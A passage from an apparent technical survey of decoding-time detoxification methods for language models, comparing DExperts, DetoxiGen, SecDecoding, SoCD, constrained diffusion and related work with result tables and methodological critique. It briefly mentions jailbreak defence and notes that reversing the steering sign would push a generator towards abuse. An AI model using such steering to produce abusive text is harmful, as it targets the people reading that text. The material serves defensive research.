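| idiot | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| teacher | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | +0.8 | 3.1 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| bit | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | +0.2 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

At strength 1, "idiot" would still have a probability of 0.11. Before combining the logits, the program discards all tokens outside the smallest set that holds 90 per cent of the generator's probability. The small models can therefore change the ranking of plausible words but can't introduce an implausible one.

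In terms of probabilities, the rule multiplies the generator's probability for $v$ by

$$\left(\frac{P^{+}(v\mid x)}{P^{-}(v\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

which is the same ratio as in GeDi. The difference is that DExperts uses the ratio itself, while Bayes' rule first converts it to a probability, which can't exceed 1. Take "teacher" and "idiot", with ratios of 2.5 and 0.1. DExperts at strength 1 always favours "teacher" by a factor of 25. Bayes' rule favours it by 24 if the prefix is already 100 to 1 likely to be toxic, but only by 1.1 if it is 100 to 1 likely to be harmless, because both sentences would then probably turn out harmless. DExperts thus steers harmless text harder than Bayes' rule requires. This may be one reason why it beats GeDi on harmless prompts, although GeDi's averaging and its power of 30 complicate the comparison.

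The expert mainly cancels what the two models have in common. Both have learned to write like people in a comment section, and subtracting one model's logits from the other's removes most of that style. In a parallel experiment on sentiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the experts on film reviews. Without the subtraction, text written by the positive expert alone tended to drift towards films. On neutral prompts, 80 per cent of its continuations were positive, compared with 94 per cent when the pair steered GPT-2.

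### Results with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Liu and colleagues took their training data from Jigsaw's later competition, Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had marked it toxic and as non-toxic if none had, and they left out the rest. This gave 159,782 toxic and 1,401,762 non-toxic comments. They trained pairs of models in three sizes, with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters per model, and used each pair to steer GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. For the standard test, they used 10,000 non-toxic prompts and graded the output with Perspective API.

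| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small pair | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
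| DExperts, medium pair | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| DExperts, large pair | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The small pair reduced toxicity at least as much as the large one, but its text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 38 instead of 32. Kumar and colleagues took their DExperts figures from the small pair. Compared with the larger pairs, MuCoLa's perplexity of 29.92 is only about 2.5 points lower.

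GeDi's very high perplexity is partly due to its recommended penalty on repeated words, which makes text less predictable. Liu and colleagues applied this penalty to GeDi but none of the other methods in the table had it. PPLM's failure here is hard to reconcile with the large reduction in toxicity that Gehman and colleagues found in 2020. Liu and colleagues chose PPLM's step size on only 20 prompts because the method is so slow, and a better setting might have worked.

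The anti-expert-only version replaces the expert with the unmodified generator. It still more than halved toxicity probability, but perplexity doubled and the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.73. In this version, the subtraction penalises every feature that distinguishes online comments from ordinary web text, including harmless ones such as informal spelling.

The human evaluation used 120 prompts and paired continuations from the large version of DExperts with continuations from four other systems. Three crowd workers judged each pair. They rated DExperts the less toxic 10 per cent more often than unsteered GPT-2, and rated the two about equally fluent. They also rated DExperts the less toxic more often than PPLM, GeDi and a GPT-2 further trained on non-toxic text. If the 10 per cent means percentage points, the gap over unsteered GPT-2 is 72 of 720 judgements,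 though workers judging the same pair probably agreed more often than they would have if their judgements were independent.

This gap looks small next to the fall in toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128 because the workers compared random continuations, while toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If all prompts were equally risky, only about 3 per cent of GPT-2's continuations would be toxic, so most pairs would contain nothing toxic. Kumar and colleagues never showed their raters unsteered text, so the DExperts evaluation is the better human evidence that steering reduces toxicity on ordinary prompts.

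Liu and colleagues also used DExperts to steer GPT-3 Ada, which they could access only through OpenAI's API. The API returned log-probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens, and DExperts adjusted these before sampling from them. PPLM and MuCoLa couldn't have run through this API. DExperts reduced the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111.

### Advantages and drawbacks compared with a binary classifier

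A pair can work with very little data. Liu and colleagues trained an expert and an anti-expert on 40,960 tokens each, about 650 comments, which took roughly three minutes on one graphics processor. On 1,000 prompts, the pair reduced average maximum toxicity to about GeDi's level, and more data improved the results further. The models in this test were copies of GPT-2 Large, so they could already generate fluent text and only had to learn what distinguishes toxic comments from non-toxic ones. Reward-Augmented Decoding used two million comments, but Deng and Raffel didn't test how few would be enough, so it is unclear whether a binary classifier needs more data than a pair does.

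The amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of candidates. A 20-token continuation takes 20 runs of each small model, compared with 400 scores for Reward-Augmented Decoding with 20 candidates per token. Judging by parameter count, the small pair adds about a third to the arithmetic for GPT-2 Large, but the measured time doubled, perhaps because the three models ran one after another.

The main restriction is that the small models must split text into exactly the same tokens as the generator, because the program adds logits token by token. A GPT-2 pair could steer GPT-3 Ada because the two families share a tokenizer, but it couldn't steer LLaMA. A binary classifier can take the generator's output as plain text and split it again with its own tokenizer, although Deng and Raffel's results with LLaMA suggest that this makes steering less effective.

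DExperts also gives less control over how toxic the result may be because, like PPLM, it has a steering strength but no threshold at which steering stops. The classifier is sensitive to everything that differs between the two sets of comments, including dialect. Unlike a binary classifier, the anti-expert can itself write toxic comments. As with PPLM, reversing the sign of the steering strength would push the generator towards abuse.

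### How small the second model can be

Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, reduced the pair to one extra model and almost no extra parameters. Their method, DetoxiGen, contrasts the generator with a "detoxifier", which despite its name has learned to write toxic text. The detoxifier is the generator itself with 100 trained vectors placed before the prompt. Only those vectors are new, and training them takes toxic comments alone. The program then combines probabilities instead of logits:

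$$P_{\text{new}}=P+\alpha\,(P-P^{-})$$

It sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. With the chosen strength of 5, a token is removed if the detoxifier assigns it more than 1.2 times the probability that the generator does. DExperts only makes such tokens less likely, while GeDi reweights candidates and also filters out those with a low probability of being non-toxic.

On GPT-2 Large, DetoxiGen had a toxicity probability of 0.115 and a perplexity of 27.54. Niu and colleagues present this as a clear improvement on DExperts, which had 0.128 and 32.41. However, they copied the older figures from the DExperts paper. When they measured unsteered GPT-2 Large themselves on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.400, not 0.520. Perspective API had probably changed in the meantime, so the small difference in toxicity between the methods means little. They did no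 human evaluation.

Niu and colleagues' experiments with mismatched model sizes are more useful. Unsteered GPT-2 XL had a toxicity probability of 0.432 on the 1,000 prompts. This fell to 0.230 with a detoxifier based on GPT-2 Small, 0.202 with Medium, 0.177 with Large and 0.124 with GPT-2 XL itself. Niu and colleagues conclude that a larger gap in size makes steering less effective. They say they see the same pattern in Meta's Llama-2 models, but the evidence there is weaker. The toxicity probability of Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 0.276 to 0.157 both with a detoxifier of 7 billion parameters and with one of its own size. The larger detoxifier did better only on average maximum toxicity, which was 0.277, compared with 0.295 for the smaller one.

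In DExperts, by contrast, the smallest pair was as effective as the largest. This is probably because its expert and anti-expert are the same size, so the weaknesses of a small model appear in both and cancel out. With a single small detoxifier, the difference from the generator reflects size as well as toxicity, and the program penalises words simply because the small model assigns them too high a probability.

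### SecDecoding: steering chat models with a safety-tuned copy

*SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the matched-pair design to chat models, using a small base model and a copy fine-tuned for safety. At each token, it measures how far the two models' output distributions diverge and uses this divergence to steer the larger target model. Where the distributions agree, safety tuning has not changed the prediction for the next word, so there is little reason to intervene. The fine-tuned model acts as the expert, and the untuned base model takes the place of the anti-expert.

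SecDecoding also has a broader aim than avoiding toxic wording. It defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chat model's safety training. Wang, Liu and colleagues report attack success rates near zero against a wide range of jailbreaks on several large language models, with very little loss of helpfulness. This result doesn't measure toxicity, because a polite answer to a dangerous request counts as a failure and a rude refusal doesn't.

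The auxiliary model has one billion parameters, and generation can be up to 1.5 times as fast as normal. The speedup comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one run. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses a small safety model in a similar way. It cites DExperts-style arithmetic as a forerunner and notes that most earlier defences with auxiliary models need at least one run of the large model for every token. A small model that drafts text can thus make up for the time it takes to steer, unlike the models in GeDi and DExperts.

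### SoCD: rewriting the training data

Steering has to run for every reply. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, instead apply a contrast between two models once, to a set of toxic texts, and then fine-tune other models on the result. Their method, SoCD (Soft Contrastive Decoding), is part of a longer pipeline called HSPD:

1. They fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model of half a billion parameters, on a collection of hate speech, so that it predicts toxic text.
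2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, receives each toxic text with an instruction to rewrite it without the toxicity and keep the meaning.
3. At every token, SoCD compares the two models' next-token probabilities and lowers the rewriter's logits for words that the toxic model favours.
4. The program produces several rewrites at different sampling temperatures, which set how random the choice of words is. It keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

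In step 3, the size of the intervention depends on the distance $\delta$ between the two distributions:

$$\alpha=\frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)},\qquad z'(v)=z(v)-\alpha\,|z^{-}(v)|$$

The subtraction applies only to the tokens whose probability under the toxic model most exceeds their probability under the rewriter, and $\alpha$ also sets the number of these tokens, within fixed limits. If $\delta=1$, then $\alpha=0.41$, and a selected token with a toxic logit of 8 loses about 3.3 from its score, which divides its odds by about 26. The absolute value ensures that a negative logit also lowers the token's score. But it makes the penalty partly arbitrary, because adding the same constant to all of a model's logits changes SoCD's penalty even though the model's probabilities stay the same. Adding a constant doesn't change the result in DExperts.

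Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four generators on the rewritten texts and tested them on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, with 25 continuations per prompt. Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, scored the continuations. The table below shows the toxicity probabilities for the kinds of hate speech covered by the training data, with perplexity in the last column.

| Generator | Unmodified | DExperts | Fine-tuned on rewritten text | Perplexity before and after fine-tuning |
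|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.42 as the starting toxicity for GPT-2 XL, but in its results that figure is the score for two competing methods. Toxicity about disability, which the training data left out, started lower on GPT-2 XL and fell by less, from 0.40 to 0.19, but ended at almost the same level. The share of distinct word pairs, a measure of variety, roughly halved on all four generators, so some of the fall in toxicity may come from safe, repetitive phrasing. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped by between one and four percentage points.

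Detoxify both selected the rewrites in step 4 and scored the final models, which could inflate the measured improvement. A version without the selection step is the fairer test of SoCD. In that version, GPT-2 XL had a toxicity probability of 0.48 after fine-tuning on rewrites produced by the instruction alone. Adding SoCD lowered it to 0.26, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on selection by Detoxify. These scores still came from Detoxify, and there was no human evaluation.

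The benefit also depended on the size of the rewriter. SoCD clearly helped with the 3-billion-parameter model, but Shao and colleagues found it nearly ineffective and slightly harmful to text quality with a 7-billion-parameter model, which was 14 times the size of the toxic model. The larger rewriter already produced milder text from the instruction alone, so the toxic model had less to correct.

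## Constrained Discrete Diffusion: toxicity as a limit on the whole text

GeDi and DExperts steer generators that write from left to right, so a word stays in the text once the generator has chosen it. Cardei and colleagues instead steer a diffusion language model, which drafts every position of a text at once and refines the draft over many steps. Their method, Constrained Discrete Diffusion (CDD), uses a toxicity threshold instead of a steering strength. Whenever a draft scores above the threshold, CDD looks for the smallest change that brings the score below it. In their test on toxic prompts, none of CDD's 1,000 texts ended above the threshold, while the best competing method left between 4 and 16 per cent above it. The strength of this evidence depends on which model graded the texts.

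### How a masked diffusion model writes

The generator in this test is the Masked Diffusion Language Model (MDLM), which has 110 million parameters. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in ordinary text with a mask token, and the network learns to predict the missing tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The share ranges from almost none to all, so the network learns to work with any amount of context.

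Generation runs in the opposite direction. The program starts with a prompt followed only by masks, and reveals a few tokens at a time. If $v_{\text{now}}$ is the share of the text that is visible and $v_{\text{next}}$ is the share that should be visible after the next step, each masked position turns into a word with probability

$$\frac{v_{\text{next}}-v_{\text{now}}}{1-v_{\text{now}}}$$

Going from 20 to 30 per cent visible, for example, gives each masked token a 12.5 per cent chance of being revealed. At MDLM's usual setting of 1,000 steps, the program reveals about one token every ten steps in a 100-token text.

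At every step, however, the network computes a probability distribution for every masked position, including those that will stay masked after that step. Taking the most likely token at each position gives a complete draft. A classifier trained on whole comments can score this draft like any other text, whereas FUDGE and Reward-Augmented Decoding have to predict from a prefix how a text will end.

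The early drafts are poor because the network predicts each position separately. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" would both fit a gap, the draft may contain "New Angeles". Such clashes disappear as more words become visible, but an early draft's toxicity score is only a rough guide to the toxicity of the finished text.

### The smallest change that meets the limit

Let $x'$ be the draft after a generation step, with one probability distribution per position, and let $y$ be a changed version of it. The text that results from taking the most likely token at each position of $y$ is $y^\star$. With toxicity score $g$ and threshold $\tau$, CDD tries to solve

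$$\min_{y}\;D_{\text{KL}}(x'\,\|\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(y^\star)<\tau$$

Mathematicians call this a projection, because it finds the nearest point in a permitted region. The measure of distance is KL divergence, summed over the positions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Natural logarithms give the result in units called nats.

Suppose that only two tokens can fill a position, one toxic with probability 0.7 and one harmless with probability 0.3. The draft contains the toxic one. To replace it, the program must move the distribution to the tie at (0.5, 0.5) and a hair beyond, which costs

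$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.5}\approx0.08\text{ nats}$$

If the generator gives the toxic token a higher probability, at (0.95, 0.05), the same move produces a KL divergence of about 0.49 nats. When several changes would each make the text acceptable, the projection therefore tends to change words that the generator predicted with less confidence.

The example also shows that the limit holds only if the program then takes the most likely token, as Cardei and colleagues assume. If it instead drew at random from a distribution in which the toxic token was only slightly less likely than the alternative, it would pick the toxic token almost half the time.

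This measure of distance protects fluency only weakly. If the first example had a third, nonsensical token with a probability of one in a million, making it the most likely token would give a distance of only 0.49 nats, and no replacement at a single position can give more than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. A penalty based on the generator's log-probability for that token, −13.8, would be far larger. CDD still favours the plausible replacement, at 0.08 nats, but the distance term does little to prevent an absurd one if the classifier's gradient points towards it.

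### Finding the change with gradients

Taking the most likely token is an abrupt choice. A slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the text exactly as it was, so the score has no useful gradient. During the search, CDD therefore gives the classifier a smoothed version of each position, known as the Gumbel-softmax relaxation:

$$\tilde y(v)=\frac{\exp\big((\log y(v)+\xi_v)/T\big)}{\sum_{v'}\exp\big((\log y(v')+\xi_{v'})/T\big)}$$

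The temperature $T$ controls the smoothing. Without the random term $\xi$, a temperature of 1 leaves (0.7, 0.3) unchanged, and a temperature of 0.1 sharpens it to (0.9998, 0.0002), which is almost a definite choice. The random term follows a Gumbel distribution, so each token gets the largest weight exactly as often as its probability implies. The classifier then takes a weighted blend of token embeddings as input, as in PPLM and MuCoLa. The tokens need no conversion because GPT-Neo, the classifier's base model, splits text into the same tokens as MDLM.

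The next step is to turn the limit into a penalty. The violation is the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't:

$$\Delta g=\max(0,\;g-\tau)$$

CDD adds two penalties for it to the distance, which gives a quantity called the augmented Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal L=D_{\text{KL}}(x'\,\|\,y)+\lambda\,\Delta g+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\Delta g^2$$

The program takes several gradient steps on the draft, ten in the toxicity test, and then raises both penalty weights:

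$$y\leftarrow y-\eta\,\nabla_y\mathcal L,\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\mu\,\Delta g(y^\star),\qquad \mu\leftarrow\min(\alpha\mu,\;\mu_{\max})$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is a growth factor greater than 1. In the toxicity test, $\lambda$ started at 0 and $\mu$ at 1. The next table shows how fast the penalty grows if the threshold is 0.25, the text's score stays at 0.65 (a violation of 0.40) and $\mu$ doubles with each update ($\alpha = 2$, chosen here for illustration).

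| Round | λ | μ | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.80 |

In the first round, the penalty is about equal to the 0.08 nats needed to replace the uncertain toxic word. By the third round, it exceeds the amount needed to replace even a word that the generator predicted with certainty. MuCoLa's multiplier works in a similar way but shrinks again when the score is well below the threshold. In CDD, the violation is never negative, so $\lambda$ can only grow until the projection ends.

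The gradient passes through the classifier to the token probabilities and doesn't have to pass through the generator, so CDD needs only the generator's output distributions. But the classifier is about twelve times the size of MDLM, so each gradient step takes much more compute than a step of ordinary generation. A single projection can take up to 1,000 rounds of ten gradient steps each.

The loop in the published pseudocode runs while the violation is smaller than a tolerance $\delta$, which must be a misprint. Followed literally, the program would skip the loop for a toxic draft and return it unchanged, but keep working on drafts that were already acceptable. Christopher and colleagues, whose Neuro-Symbolic Diffusion framework applies the same procedure to text, molecules and robot paths, print the same condition, but they explain that the loop continues until the violation falls below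 $\delta$ or the rounds run out. That reading also fits the results, since the literal version couldn't have removed any violations.

### Results on toxic prompts

For the main test, Cardei and colleagues took prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with toxicity scores above 0.5 and perplexity below 30, and generated 1,000 continuations of 100 tokens with each method. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL and used Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to rate fluency and coherence together from 0 to 100. The last three columns give the share of texts that scored above each toxicity threshold.

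| Method | Mean perplexity | Median perplexity | Coherence | Above 0.25 | Above 0.50 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 18.8 | 18.0 | 42.7 | 33.2% | 21.6% | 13.1% |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 46.4 | 34.1 | 18.9 | 16.1% | 8.4% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, strength 2 | 26.5 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 31.5% | 19.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, strength 9 | 81.8 | 19.2 | 38.9 | 30.6% | 19.6% | 11.7% |
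| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 15.7 | 14.6 | 57.1 | 34.9% | 27.8% | 23.1% |
| MDLM (110 million) | 46.7 | 39.8 | 20.0 | 32.1% | 23.2% | 17.2% |
| CDD, threshold 0.25 | 61.6 | 45.4 | 20.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CDD, threshold 0.50 | 59.4 | 44.2 | 20.3 | – | 0% | 0% |
| CDD, threshold 0.75 | 54.9 | 43.5 | 20.9 | – | – | 0% |

The coherence scores are low because MDLM produces poor text even without CDD. CDD didn't make them worse, but the test can't show whether it would preserve good prose. CDD's texts score 20 out of 100, barely higher than PPLM's. The same table presents PPLM's score as a 56 per cent loss of coherence because GPT-2 started from 43. Cardei and colleagues describe CDD as improving coherence, but the gain at the strictest threshold is 0.14 points, which is noise given that coherence ranged from 18.6 to 20.6 when they varied the projection settings on 200 samples.

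At the strictest threshold, median perplexity rose by 14 per cent and mean perplexity by 32 per cent, which suggests that some texts worsened much more than others. The projection would produce this pattern if it left most drafts almost untouched and occasionally forced in very unlikely words.

All the texts ended below the toxicity threshold in every setting tested, even when the program projected less often or began projecting only after part of the text was visible.

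### Running time and the missing filter

The time measurements come from a separate run with 1,024 tokens per text and 100 diffusion steps.

| Method | Mean, seconds | Median, seconds | 75th percentile, seconds | Mean relative to own generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 1 |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 878 | 870 | 887 | 85 |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, strength 2 | 1,387 | 1,387 | 1,388 | 135 |
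| GPT-2 with FUDGE, strength 9 | 1,482 | 1,480 | 1,484 | 144 |
| Llama 3.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.5 | 1 |
| MDLM | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1 |
| CDD, threshold 0.25 | 401 | 9.7 | 11.7 | 87 |
| CDD, threshold 0.50 | 231 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 50 |
| CDD, threshold 0.75 | 64 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 14 |

Cardei and colleagues conclude that CDD adds the least overhead of the steering methods. This is true in seconds, but relative to the unsteered generator, CDD at the strictest threshold slows generation slightly more than PPLM does. Its mean time of 401 seconds is also far above the median. Three quarters of the texts took less than 12 seconds, so the remaining quarter must have averaged about 26 minutes each.

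Filtering unsteered MDLM drafts with the same classifier would probably have produced an acceptable text within the 401 seconds that CDD takes on average. A filter would also have a violation rate of zero, because it would return only texts that passed. If all prompts were equally risky and the 32.1 per cent violation rate also held for longer texts, MDLM would need about 1.5 drafts per text, or 7 seconds plus scoring time. Some prompts are much riskier, but MDLM could generate 87 drafts in 401 seconds. Even if 95 per cent of a prompt's drafts failed, the chance of finding an acceptable one among 87 would be about 99 per cent.

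A filter would also work with any generator. The CDD system has 1.4 billion parameters, almost all of them in the classifier. Llama 3.2 with the same classifier as a filter would be less than twice that size. On the same assumptions, this setup would need about 25 seconds per text plus scoring, and Llama's coherence rating without steering was 57. The experiment didn't compare CDD with a filter, so it can't show that CDD's projection is worth the extra computation for toxicity.

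### Grading by the classifier that did the steering

Cardei and colleagues state that the violation rates are "based on a surrogate model". The only toxicity classifier they describe is the GPT-Neo model that CDD uses for steering, so the same model was almost certainly used to grade the outputs. If so, the violation rate is zero because CDD keeps changing a draft until the classifier scores it below the threshold, and the same classifier then scores it again. The result shows that the search nearly always succeeds, which is an achievement for such an irregular optimisation problem, but it provides no independent evidence that the texts are harmless.

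The comparison with the other methods is also uneven. PPLM and FUDGE each used their own classifier for steering, and GPT-Neo, which was not involved in that steering, then scored their texts. PPLM's fall from 33.2 to 16.1 per cent is therefore better evidence of reduced toxicity than CDD's fall to zero, though all three classifiers were trained on Jigsaw comments and may share some errors.

CDD's stopping rule checks the decoded text, which is made of real tokens, so a blend of embeddings that happens to confuse the classifier isn't enough to end the search. But the search can still end on a fluent insult that the classifier misreads. The projection also leaves a draft unchanged if it already scores below the threshold, so with a classifier that caught 93 per cent of toxic texts, the other 7 per cent would stay as they were. In MuCoLa's test, Perspective API similarly scored some texts as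 toxic that the steering classifier had accepted.

All the prompts are toxic, yet two thirds of unsteered GPT-2's texts scored below 0.25. The classifier therefore probably scored each continuation without its prompt. If so, a continuation such as "and everyone I know agrees" would pass even after an abusive sentence.

Constrained Discrete Diffusion also tests CDD on generating molecules that are easy to make. The standard scoring program, RDKit, has no gradient, so a copy of GPT-2 trained to imitate its scores was used for steering, and RDKit itself graded the results. The toxicity test has no such separate grading. CDD again had no violations at any of four thresholds. This shows that following an imperfect surrogate can satisfy the true criterion, at least when that criterion is a fixed formula and the surrogate has learned from its exact values. At the strictest threshold, CDD also reduced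 the number of valid molecules from 895 to 353.

Christopher and colleagues suggest an even safer arrangement, in which the search follows the surrogate's gradient but stops only when the exact test passes. Toxicity has no exact test, so the nearest equivalent would be a second classifier trained on different data, or human readers checking the finished texts.

### What the convergence theorem requires

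Cardei and colleagues support their method with a theorem that drafts approach the set of acceptable texts as generation proceeds. If $C$ is that set, $D(x'_t,C)$ is the distance from the draft at step $t$ to it, and $s$ is the step after $t$, the theorem has the form

$$D(x'_s,C)\le(1-a_t)\,D(x'_t,C)+a_{t+1}^2\,G^2$$

Here $a_t$ is proportional to the step size, and $G$ is an upper limit on the length of the gradient of the generator's log-probability. If $a_t=0.1$, each step would remove a tenth of the remaining distance, apart from a small error in the last term.

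The theorem assumes that $C$ is prox-regular, which roughly means that every draft close enough to $C$ has exactly one nearest acceptable draft. Convex sets, which have no dents or holes, always meet this condition, and some gently curved sets do too. The set of acceptable drafts under a toxicity limit doesn't, and neural networks aren't the reason. Suppose a draft has two words, the first either "shut" or "stand" and the second either "up" or "down". Of the four combinations, only "shut up" is rude. If "shut" and "up" each have a probability of 0.7, the program can repair the draft by changing either word, and "stand up" and "shut down" are both 0.08 nats away. The tie remains however close the two probabilities come to 0.5, as long as they are equal, so there are drafts arbitrarily close to $C$ with two nearest acceptable versions. The same thing happens wherever toxicity depends on a combination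 of words, and judging combinations is the main reason for scoring a whole draft.

The problem is worse with a neural classifier, because the set of texts it scores below 0.25 has no simple shape. The theorem also assumes that the program finds the exact nearest point. The augmented Lagrangian method guarantees this for convex problems, but with a neural classifier its gradient steps may settle on a change much larger than necessary. Christopher and colleagues limit their guarantee to convex sets and rely on experiments for other sets.

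The printed proof has problems even if its assumptions hold. It uses $2(x-P(x))$, where $P(x)$ is the nearest point in $C$, as the gradient of the KL distance, but this is the gradient of squared Euclidean distance. It also drops a term near the end, and restoring it cancels the shrinking factor $(1-a_t)$. The final inequality bounds the earlier draft's distance by the later draft's, the reverse of what the theorem states. These problems don't affect the measured results, which come from checking each draft and continuing until it passes. But users of CDD are relying on that check and the classifier that performs it, without a mathematical guarantee that the search will succeed.

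### IterRef: remasking and trying again

A diffusion model can also follow a classifier without gradients. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Through Iterative Refinement*, start from the problem that a masked diffusion model can't normally correct a word it has revealed. Their method, IterRef, hides some of the words again, lets the generator fill the gaps afresh and compares the two versions. If $r$ is the classifier's probability that the completed draft is non-toxic, the program accepts the new version with probability

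$$\min\Big(1,\;\exp\frac{r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}}{\alpha}\Big)$$

A better version always replaces the old one. With $\alpha=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, a version that scores 0.1 lower has a 37 per cent chance of replacing it, and one that scores 0.3 lower has a 5 per cent chance. Occasionally accepting a worse version keeps the search from getting stuck.

Lee and colleagues prove that if the program repeated this forever, each text would appear in proportion to its original probability times $e^{r/\alpha}$. This is the formula of Reward-Augmented Decoding at strength 10, applied to the whole text instead of the next word. The method makes toxic texts rarer but has no threshold that every text must meet. Because all the replacement words come from the generator, it is less likely than CDD to force in an absurd word.

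The main toxicity experiments steer *towards* toxic text, as a test of control, but they still show when a classifier's score is useful. With MDLM and a fixed amount of computation, refining the draft at a single point early in generation gave a toxicity result of 7 out of 100. Refining it at a single point near the end gave 38, and spreading the refinement evenly gave 65. Early drafts are mostly guesswork, so they contain little that a classifier can usefully score. Revising repeatedly also worked much better than choosing once from many candidates. With LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, one round with 32 candidates gave 3, while eight rounds with four candidates each gave 54.

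A smaller experiment had the opposite aim. Lee and colleagues took the 15 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that a toxicity classifier ranked as most toxic, and generated 20 continuations of each with LLaDA. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model, far smaller than the generator, supplied the scores. When IterRef used at least four times the computation of plain generation, fewer than 10 per cent of the texts were toxic. It also did better than picking the best of several finished drafts with the same computation. The CDD test lacks this comparison. The result suggests that steering can be worth the effort on the most difficult prompts, where a filter rarely finds an acceptable draft.

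However, the grading has the same weakness as CDD's. Lee and colleagues name no toxicity classifier other than the one they used for steering, even though they steered for fluency with GPT-2 Small and graded it with GPT-2 XL. Their examples show why a second measure of toxicity matters. The steered model tended to lower its toxicity score by finishing the sentence as though somebody else had said it. Turning an insult into a quotation can make a text less hostile, but it can also leave the insult in place with a different speaker, and a RoBERTa score can't show which of these a reader would see.

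### The Safety-Aware Denoiser: avoiding a set of examples

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, tested steering on the same two generators with a separate grader. Their method, SAD, has no trained classifier. The user supplies 500 to 1,000 examples of unsafe text. At each step in the first part of generation, the program measures how closely the current draft matches each example, position by position. It then averages the examples, giving the closest ones more weight. The average contains a distribution $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ over possible tokens for every position, and the program pushes the generator's prediction $p$ away from it:

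$$\log p_{\text{new}}=\log p+b\,\big(\log p-\log p_{\text{unsafe}}\big)+\text{constant}$$

This has the same form as DExperts without its expert, except that a weighted set of examples replaces the anti-expert. The strength $b$ rises when the draft resembles the examples and falls when it doesn't.

The method derives from an exact formula, which fails in practice because it gives zero weight to any example that differs from the draft in even one visible word. After a few steps, no examples are left. Yusuf and colleagues therefore allow mismatches with a small penalty. An insult that appears one position later in the draft than in an example still doesn't match, and averaging each position separately loses the connections between words.

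Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta, graded the output on toxic prompts. It also covers hazards other than toxicity.

| Generator | Unsafe without steering | Unsafe with SAD, best and worst example sets |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 38.4% | 32.6% to 33.4% |
| LLaDA-8B | 19.8% | 14.8% to 17.6% |

For MDLM, the best result was a reduction of about 15 per cent in unsafe texts, whereas CDD removed all the violations that its own classifier could find. The grader can't explain all of this difference, because the two experiments also used different methods, text lengths and definitions of harm. FK Steering develops several drafts in parallel and repeatedly copies those that a reward model prefers. With eight drafts, it produced a similar share of unsafe text to SAD but took about 29 times as long.

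Yusuf and colleagues write that their practical method is "not a safety certificate", and one of their results shows why caution is needed. They tested a version of LLaDA trained to follow instructions on a set of harmful requests. Without steering, it refused 87.4 per cent of them and produced harmful answers to 4.6 per cent, according to automatic graders. With SAD, harmful answers barely changed, at 4.2 per cent, but refusals fell to 6.6 per cent. Most of the refusals had become replies that counted as neither refusals nor harmful answers, which could be useful, evasive or garbled. Yusuf and colleagues warn that both graders may react to the style of a reply, and they leave human evaluation to future work.

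## SASA and embedding search: steering without a separate small model

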